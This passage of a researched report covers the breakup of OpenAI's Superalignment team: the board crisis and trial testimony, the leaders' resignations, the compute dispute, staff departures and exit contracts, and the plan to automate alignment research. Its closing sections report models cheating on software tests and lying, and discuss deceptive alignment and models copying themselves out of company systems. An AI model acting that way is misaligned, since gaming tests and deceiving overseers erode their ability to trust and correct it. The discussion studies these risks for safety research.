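He explained his part when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he had thought for at least a year about removing Altman. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI),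 meaning AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work.

Sutskever connected the firing to safety, but only loosely. Helen Toner, another director who voted for it, testified that there was "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to the board's oversight. These complaints were about how Altman ran the company, not about the Superalignment team's budget or research. Altman told the same court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

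The sworn accounts from Sutskever and Toner point to a long breakdown of trust as the reason for the firing. At the time, many people suspected a more dramatic reason. "What did Ilya see?" became a common question online after a press report that the firing might be linked to a secret project on AI reasoning.

After Altman was fired, OpenAI president Brockman resigned, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). On November 20, Sutskever said he "deeply regrets" his role in the firing and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He later told the court in the Musk-Altman case that he had feared "the company would be destroyed" and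 called his change of side a "Hail Mary". Altman returned as chief executive within days of his firing, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

Sutskever remained an employee, and some press reports said he was still leading the team from outside the office. Kahn's sources denied this, saying he never came back to work after Altman's return and had no access to the team's research. If they are right, Leike ran the team alone for nearly six months, more than half of its existence. OpenAI published the weak-to-strong paper and launched the grant program during this period.

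### The week of May 13

Sutskever announced in a post on X on Tuesday, May 14, that he was leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reproduced the post, and Metz (2024) reported the news that evening in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. In the post, Sutskever predicted that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". He endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati, along with Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist. He said his next project mattered to him personally and that he would reveal it later.

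Leike followed within hours with a post that said only "I resigned". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, dates the post to Tuesday, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to Wednesday, May 15. Leike must have posted before 8:43 on Wednesday morning in New York, when Hetzner's article came out. A post late on Tuesday evening in California would explain the difference, because it would already have been Wednesday on the East Coast. Kahn gives Friday as the day of the resignation, but that was when Leike explained it.

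In his thread on Friday, May 17, Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for "quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He said that for the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it was sometimes short of compute, and that its research was getting harder to do. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

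According to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike wrote that OpenAI was "long overdue" in getting serious about what AGI would mean. He ended by asking the employees who were staying to act with the gravity their work called for, and telling them he believed they could change the company's culture.

Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. John Schulman, a cofounder who had not been on the team, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, as TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI* reported, citing Wired.

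Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post within a few days. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI's safety work had to keep growing to "match the stakes of each new model". They said this would take "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", strong security, and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and that empirical understanding could help guide the work.

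Kahn saw this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the models OpenAI was building. But the Superalignment team had spent most of its time on experiments, so "theoretical" describes it poorly. The disagreement is more about which problem the experiments should address. In a feedback loop, developers test a model and fix what it does wrong before they build the next one. This works only if somebody notices the mistakes, and the team was preparing for models whose mistakes people would miss.

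Altman and Brockman's approach does have the advantage of testing actual models, so its conclusions about those models don't depend on an analogy. The team had to rely on imperfect substitutes because nobody had a superhuman model to study in 2024.

### Did products come before safety?

Leike is the most important source for the claim that OpenAI put products before safety. He co-led the team, made the claim under his own name, and gave up a senior job. The refused compute requests support his claim, but he didn't say which products had taken priority over which safety work.

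Murati's testimony in the Musk trial comes closest to an example. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she testified Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever's document for the board of directors seems to have covered the same episode, but he said in an October 2025 deposition that he had heard about it from Murati and never checked it with Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. If Murati is right, Altman was willing to weaken a safety check on a product. That would fit Leike's charge about culture, but we can learn little from it about the team's long-term research.

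OpenAI had commercial reasons to favor products. Hetzner pointed out that Altman was prepared to spend billions of dollars a year pursuing AGI and needed investors to keep paying for it, which meant staying ahead of rivals such as Google. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a new model that could hold spoken conversations, in the same week as the resignations. The timing, which critics noticed, does not by itself prove that OpenAI put products ahead of safety research, because a company can release a product while funding that research.

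Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto, blamed a split over money. He told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and testimony about November 2023 suggests the split was less simple, because even the people who had wanted Altman gone disagreed about what should follow. After Altman's firing, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about it.

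Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the fullest case against the company in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI, because it had the best models to study, excellent colleagues and a great deal of money. He reasoned that anyone who quit was giving up perhaps the best chance to work on the problem they thought most important, and would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

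Salib then considered whether the team might have become unnecessary because OpenAI had already worked out how to make AI safe, or had learned that it would never build anything dangerous. In that case, the team's leaders might have been exaggerating the risks to stay relevant. He found this implausible, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. He also did not accept an honest change of mind as an excuse. He thought a company that had described its own work as a threat to humanity ten months earlier should not close the team meant to deal with that threat, whatever it had learned since.

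The argument works well against the idea that the team had become obsolete, but its first step is weaker. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which had strong models of its own, so he could continue the research after leaving OpenAI. His departure shows that he expected to do better work elsewhere. That is bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company had given up on safety.

Salib also counted Sutskever's resignation as a warning, but Sutskever has never described it that way under oath. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported that when asked in the 2025 deposition why he left, he said he had "a big new vision" and thought a new company would suit it better. His OpenAI shares, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, may have given him a reason to be tactful. But he also testified that the company's chief executive had a pattern of lying, so he probably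 wasn't choosing his words just to protect the share price.

The charge that safety lost out should also be narrower. The evidence better fits the view that safety work grew where it helped sell products, while research on superhuman models, which would earn nothing for years, had to compete with everything else for chips. OpenAI had far more people aligning its current models than preparing for future ones, and it needed them because customers want models that follow instructions.

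### The loss of Sutskever's influence

Most of Kahn's sources thought the team suffered because Sutskever could no longer defend it. The dates fit this well. The sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, and Leike complained that the team had been sailing against the wind for "the past few months". As a cofounder and director, Sutskever could take an argument about chips to the top of the company. After Sutskever tried to remove Altman and Altman returned, Leike had to make that argument to executives who worked for Altman.

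Kahn reported no evidence that those executives were punishing the team. His sources described a loss of political capital, which can happen without anyone seeking revenge. Nor was anyone at OpenAI obviously winding the team down. It went on to publish its main paper and begin giving out grants, and it was slightly larger in May 2024 than when it started.

One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Leike's statement partly supports this, since he said he had disagreed with the leadership for "quite some time". Losing Sutskever is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. The team would have needed him to protect its resources only if the other leaders preferred to spend the money on something else. His loss explains why the team lost arguments after November, but not why it had to argue for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

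Sutskever, the team's defender, risked his position over Altman's conduct, and the team suffered when it lost him. The trial shows that this fight had little to do with the team.

The trial is less useful for explaining the closure itself. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the lawyers to that subject. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The lawyers had little reason to ask why OpenAI dissolved a research team six months after the crisis. The jury's verdict for OpenAI doesn't settle whether Leike was right, and Musk said he would appeal it, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

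### A separate team, or safety across research?

OpenAI's leaders may also have come to think that superhuman alignment should not have its own team. Altman and Brockman came closest to saying so when they wrote of "harmony of safety and capabilities", and moving the team's members into other research groups is consistent with that view. Kwon made a similar point in July 2024, when he told the senators that the promised compute had always been for safety work across the company.

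There is a reasonable case for spreading the work across teams, because researchers who sit with the people training a model can influence it while it is being built and learn about new capabilities early. OpenAI had already spread out its practical alignment work in this way.

Research without a deadline can lose out to research that has one. Someone in a product-minded group who spends half their time on superhuman models will find that the other half keeps expanding. A separate team can refuse such work, and its leader can complain in public when it runs short of resources. But the Superalignment team was separate and had a published promise of compute, and it still didn't get the compute, so being separate protected it less than one might have hoped.

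Later events suggest that OpenAI did prefer to place safety work within research. In July 2026 it merged safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. In May 2024, too, a safety leader left and the work moved into research. But a decision made two years later, under different managers and with much stronger models, is only weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2024.

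The bigger problem with this explanation is that nobody seems to have argued about spreading the work out before the resignations. In July 2023 OpenAI wanted both a dedicated team and contributions from many others. In his thread, Leike wrote about priorities and compute, and did not complain that anyone wanted to break up his team. A belief in spreading the work out could explain what OpenAI did with the 25 people who were left, but not why their leaders had gone.

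### A reorganization after two resignations

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI lost both leaders of a small team in one evening and reorganized the people who remained. None of the main participants has argued for this at length, and the closest published version is the "commonplace story" of a shrinking division, which Salib described in order to reject it. But the order of events supports this explanation. OpenAI told the team's members about the closure after Leike had resigned. It reassigned them instead of laying them off, put a cofounder in charge of alignment research, and published three of the team's major papers over the next two months.

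The resignations explain the timing, but not why OpenAI closed the team when it could have appointed a new head. It had a successor for Sutskever as chief scientist on the day he left, and Schulman, who took over the team's subject, could as easily have led the existing team. Calling the reorganization routine also ignores Leike's resignation in protest. If he left because the team lacked support, then OpenAI's treatment of the team led to the resignation that supposedly caused the closure.

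Knowing when OpenAI's executives first discussed closing the team would help explain why it ended. If they discussed it before May 14, Leike may have been reacting to a decision already made, and his "breaking point" could have been the closure itself. If they first discussed it afterward, they took at most three days to give up what the company had called its chief basic research bet.

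## Who left OpenAI, where did they go, and what were they free to say?

Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Saunders and Kokotajlo had all left OpenAI before it closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, and many more people left over the following months. Journalists tended to treat them all as one group of safety researchers, although several had never been on the team.

The table covers the best-known departures from early 2024 to early 2025. A blank cell means the fact is unconfirmed. "By August" means that *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named the person as having already left.

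| Name | Role at OpenAI | On the team? | Left in | Stated reason | First destination | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Interpretability researcher | Yes | February 2024 | Lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI | | |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher | Yes | April 2024 | OpenAI fired him | Own investment fund | Runs the fund (2025) |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning researcher | Earlier | April 2024 | OpenAI fired him | Anthropic | New York University and Anthropic (February 2026) |
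| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | No | April 2024 | Lost confidence in OpenAI | AI Futures Project | AI Futures Project (2026) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, team co-lead | Yes | May 2024 | A new project | Safe Superintelligence | Its chief executive (2025) |
| Jan Leike | Team co-lead | Yes | May 2024 | Products ahead of safety | Anthropic | Anthropic (January 2026) |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | No | May 2024 | Leike's concerns, and weak accountability | | |
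| Collin Burns | Researcher | Yes | By August 2024 | | | |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Researcher | Probably | By August 2024 | | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Jeff Wu | Research lead | Yes | By August 2024 | | | |
| Steven Bills | Researcher | | By August 2024 | | | |
| Jonathan Uesato | Researcher | | By August 2024 | | Anthropic | Anthropic (2025) |
| Yuri Burda | Researcher | Yes | By August 2024 | | | |
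| Todor Markov | Researcher | | By August 2024 | | Anthropic | Anthropic (April 2025) |
| John Schulman | Cofounder | No | August 2024 | To focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic | Thinking Machines (2025) |
| Miles Brundage | Policy adviser | No | October 2024 | To publish more freely | Independent policy work | AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit (2026) |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | No | November 2024 | Found it harder to trust that his work there would do good | Independent research | Independent research |
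| Steven Adler | Safety researcher | No | November 2024 | | Independent writing | |

Kirchner is listed as only "probably" a team member because the evidence is that his name is on two of the team's papers. Wu's membership is more certain because Izmailov wrote on an old version of his own website that he had worked on the team "under Jeff Wu, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever".

Anthropic hired at least six of these eighteen people, some from the team and some from elsewhere in OpenAI. Leike joined on May 28, 2024, two weeks after resigning. In January 2026, Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how models respond to users' mental health problems, left OpenAI to work under him, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*.

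Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI but was not on the Superalignment team, left in November 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines, Murati's AI company. She left that company in the summer of 2026, saying the job was affecting her health and she wanted a narrower role. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve later AI systems, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

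### How large was the exodus?

The most widely quoted figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. AGI safety here means preventing a future AGI system from causing a catastrophe. The count therefore included people outside the Superalignment team but excluded most of the much larger staff who worked on current models.

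Even so, 30 is a surprisingly low starting figure. Kahn reported that the Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned. Adding the leaders, members who left earlier, and people from other teams should bring the total well over 30. Kokotajlo must have used a narrower definition than team membership, perhaps leaving out engineers or people whose projects he thought had little to do with AGI.

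The 14 departures are easier to match with names. Goldman listed eight: Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov and Schulman. Sutskever, Leike and the four who had left by April bring the total to 14. The match could be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo didn't publish a list and Izmailov was no longer working on safety when OpenAI fired him. Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months, so he presumably relied on former colleagues to know who was still there.

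Seven of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Aschenbrenner, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Leike, Sutskever and Wu. This count doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI safety. It is a heavy loss in under nine months, although this was only one of the team's groups and the others may have lost fewer people.

The other five authors were Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar. Goldman does not list any of them among the departures, and Baker, Gao and Joglekar were still publishing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. Kokotajlo said that some former team members had moved to other groups at the company where they could work on similar projects.

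An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safe AI systems, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. These statements don't contradict Kokotajlo's figures. OpenAI could have weakened his case by saying how many people it had hired to do the same work, but it gave no number.

Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products. He also complained of a chilling effect on research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining more say over what researchers could publish. He acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left.

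Schulman is a clear exception. When he announced his move to Anthropic, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. His departure should therefore count as a loss of expertise but not as a protest.

The departures could hurt OpenAI even if AGI is far off. Goldman pointed out that people working on AGI safety had developed some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. The loss matters more if AGI itself is a serious risk, but she noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered AGI decades away and the fear of it overblown.

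### The dismissals of April 2024

The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the matter and said it was unclear what the two had leaked. Hemmadi (2024) summarized the report on April 12 in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*.

In an interview with podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important research. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and he said the human resources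 department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

In the spring of 2024, a company lawyer questioned him. He said the questions covered his views on AGI and government, what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI. The alleged leak was a document about safety and security on the way to AGI, which the company found when it searched his files. He had shared it with three outside researchers for comments.

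Aschenbrenner said OpenAI staff commonly shared safety ideas with outsiders at the time and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that this wasn't sensitive because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment.

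This defense is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI had set four years as a deadline for solving alignment, not as a forecast, so a document showing when it was planning for AGI would reveal slightly more than the announcement did. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, so the line would have told outsiders little.

According to Aschenbrenner, the company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document, and objected to his telling outsiders that AGI would become a government project. He admitted that he had sometimes been undiplomatic and said OpenAI had no obligation to keep employing him. But he also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the warning he had already received over the security memo.

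An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the security incident and said OpenAI had dealt with it before he joined. If so, he could not have written his memo a few weeks before the incident, so either one account is wrong or he and the spokeswoman are describing different events.

Before that denial, OpenAI's silence had made Aschenbrenner's version seem stronger. The company did not respond to Transformer for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and the blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the firing appeared to be retaliation against a whistleblower and that he had seen no denials. Both sides agree that OpenAI called the document a leak, but they disagree about whether he would have kept his job if he had never gone to the board, which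 only the company's own records could settle.

Much less is known about Izmailov's dismissal. He had moved from the Superalignment team to work on reasoning, so his dismissal is weak evidence about how OpenAI treated the team. In his biography for ICLR, he describes his work on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and on weak-to-strong generalization, but doesn't say how he left. Anthropic hired him, and he contributed to its Claude 3.7 model before starting as a professor at New York University in the fall of 2025.

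### How the exit contracts worked

OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity, a share in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Employees who leave can normally keep their vested equity, much as they keep salary they have already earned.

Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, on May 17, 2024, that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade employees who signed it to acknowledge that it existed, which helps explain how OpenAI used such terms for years without the public finding out.

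On May 22, Piper published a second report in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. It described a letter in which OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The release contained the non-disparagement clause, and employees who signed it got only the equity they had already earned.

In practice they often had much less time. In two cases Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, too little time to get proper legal advice on a document that could cost them millions of dollars. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

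One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he might not be able to sell it. OpenAI is private, so its staff can't sell shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company arranges. Anyone excluded from all of them would find it hard to turn their shares into money.

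The founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI equity allowed OpenAI to decide who took part in tender offers. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it fired, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose what would probably have been a very large sum. Aschenbrenner also refused. His first equity had not quite vested, but OpenAI offered him nearly a million dollars' worth if he signed.

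### Altman's apology and the release

OpenAI first responded to Piper's reporting by saying that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change in policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered only, "This statement reflects reality."

On May 18 Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI and that he "did not know this was happening". Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

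The leaked documents make this hard to accept. Altman signed the holding company's founding documents on April 10, 2023, Kwon signed a letter with the 60-day demand, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature shows that he approved the powers he said he knew nothing about. It doesn't prove that he was lying, because a busy executive can sign papers without reading them closely.

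According to Fortune (2025), Markov, by then at Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an April 2025 court declaration and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit practices and how involved he had been. Markov filed the declaration in support of a brief by twelve former employees, including Saunders and Wu, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel former employees' vested equity. It told them in a memo that it had not canceled any and never would, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the clauses against disparaging the company or recruiting its staff, according to CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees.

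The release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. Piper later said that Sutskever was one of them. The release also left OpenAI's power over tender offers in place, although a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change.

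### The right to warn

People who were allowed to criticize OpenAI were still not allowed to reveal its secrets. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, and some of those still at the company signed anonymously.

They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide when the channels had failed, and a mistaken disclosure could help competitors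 or people who wanted to misuse the technology.

The signatories did not describe specific dangers they had seen at work. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered the letter along with Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. The lack of specifics made his charge harder to check, but people still bound by confidentiality can't easily publish them.

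Saunders was more specific when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He thought AGI might be only three years away and said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about it alone. His testimony supports Aschenbrenner's general complaint about security, though not his account of being fired.

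California has since enacted part of the right to warn. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reports a problem.

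This is much narrower than what the signatories wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may not be protected. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and managers, but not to journalists or the public. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect a wider group of AI workers and stop employers from making them sign away that protection.

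### How the contracts affect the evidence

The non-disparagement clause makes the silence of people who left before May 23, 2024, almost useless as evidence, because most of them would have avoided public criticism whether they were satisfied with OpenAI or furious with it. Their praise is also hard to interpret, because the contract allowed praise but not criticism.

Sutskever praised OpenAI in his farewell message, but this is weak evidence of his views because, under a mutual agreement, he may still not be free to contradict it in public. His later court testimony is better evidence, since he was under oath. Schulman left after OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause, so his statement that the company supported alignment research deserves more weight than Sutskever's message.

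The contracts also affected who spoke up first. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had refused to sign, and gave up a lot of money or expected to. People willing to do so were probably angrier with OpenAI than the average former employee. Leike posted his criticism on May 17, before the release, but he had resigned only days earlier and may still have been within the 60 days he had to sign. The earliest public accounts therefore came mostly from OpenAI's strongest critics, while people with milder complaints had good reason to keep quiet.

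This gave Kahn's sources a believable reason to stay anonymous in his report about the team's compute, which he published two days before OpenAI released its former staff. Aschenbrenner then supported part of the account under his own name. He told Patel that OpenAI had used the 20 percent promise to recruit many people to the team, and that there had been a decision not to keep it. But OpenAI had fired him, and he did not say who made the decision or how much compute the team received.

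Former employees spoke more freely after the release. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Krueger had called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency at OpenAI, and others signed an open letter in April 2025 opposing its plan to become a for-profit company. These statements are mostly about how OpenAI was run and include little about the team. The release allowed former employees to criticize OpenAI but not to share confidential information, which may be why nobody has published the team's compute budget.

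### Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They planned only one product, a safe superintelligence, and did not intend to sell anything before it was ready. They said this would protect the research from short-term commercial pressure. They also said they would improve capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead.

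This would avoid the competition with products that Leike had complained about at OpenAI. But a company with no products can't learn from the mistakes that millions of users uncover, which is the kind of feedback Altman and Brockman relied on. It still has to compete with other developers, and its investors will eventually want their money back.

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. Gross left that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine such systems until they see them. He also suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life. Safe Superintelligence had not yet published a method for doing that, or any alignment experiments that outsiders could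 compare with the Superalignment team's.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that AI systems able to do AI research could then produce superintelligence within about a year. He expected the US government to become heavily involved, and he wanted AI companies to protect their models much better from foreign spies.

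His plan for alignment is close to the Superalignment team's, and both include automating alignment research with a large share of the company's compute. He told Patel that he considered the problem even more solvable than when he joined OpenAI. He compared the effort he wanted to Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development.

He was much less confident that companies would carry out his alignment plan well. If AI progress went from human level to far beyond it within a year, as he forecast, researchers would have only months to check each new generation of models before relying on it to align the next. A method that works when there is time to study its failures might not work at that speed.

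Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essays. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by summer 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund invests in companies that should benefit from rapid AI progress, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. Its returns depend on whether he is right about the demand for AI, so high returns would not be evidence that he is right about alignment.

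## What have the researchers who joined Anthropic shown about automating alignment research?

Jan Leike continued to pursue the Superalignment team's central aim after he moved to Anthropic in May 2024. TIME wrote after the move that his mission had not changed. He now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, and describes its research as working out how to align an automated alignment researcher. The team works on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, which were both in the 2023 plan, and on protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former OpenAI researcher at Anthropic, worked on two studies in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research.

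### What the plan assumes

As well as gradual progress and only moderately superhuman models, the plan assumes that base models will not be deceptively aligned. Burns and colleagues assumed that these models would be very capable but have no long-term goals. They also listed three other assumptions:

- The concepts that people bring out of a model, such as whether a statement is true, will hold up when developers train another model against them. Otherwise, a small amount of such training must be enough.
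- A superhuman model will have a concept such as honesty in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model does, and people will be able to bring it out.
- People can keep a research model from causing a catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

They thought it important to write these down because alignment plans that look different often depend on closely related assumptions, so several plans could fail for the same reason.

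The assumption about base models covers less of the problem than it did in 2023, because developers now do much more reinforcement learning after pretraining. That extra training could give a model goals it didn't have as a base model. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models with a lot of this training behaved worryingly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic.

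He later said the memo had aged badly. By November 2025, Anthropic's newest model scored much better in automated audits than its models from May. In such an audit, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third judges the conversation. Leike called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and he was struck by how well simple changes to the training data had worked.

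He also described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models write. He expected the transition to an automated alignment researcher to be fairly continuous, but warned that AI capabilities might improve much faster after that, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence. In that case, progress would no longer be gradual at the stage where the plan depends on it.

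### Must the researcher already be aligned?

In his 2023 interview with Leike, Filan objected that an AI must already be aligned before people can trust it to do alignment research. An automated alignment researcher would need to be creative, plan toward a goal and be very good at thinking about misalignment, a combination that might itself be dangerous. If the team could align such a system, he asked, "do you even have any problems left for it to solve?"

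Leike answered that aligning superintelligence would involve many further problems. A superintelligent system could do far more than research, so people would have to align it on its other tasks too. They would also want much more confidence than a set of tests can give. In his 2026 essay, he added that people could understand the work of a human-level alignment researcher, since "it's our domain of expertise after all".

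Leike also suggested judging whether a model was safe enough for the job by measuring how consistently it can lie, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and comparing this with how much it helps researchers. The plan works only if models become useful for alignment research before they become dangerously good at deception. Leike told Filan that this was "an empirical question", so his answer explains how the plan could work but doesn't show that it will.

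The same AI could also speed up work on making models more capable. Leike thought that if both kinds of research got equal help from AI, alignment would benefit more, because far fewer people work on it. But this assumes that both are equally easy to automate. A reader commenting on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggested that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, whereas judging alignment depends on people who may be wrong.

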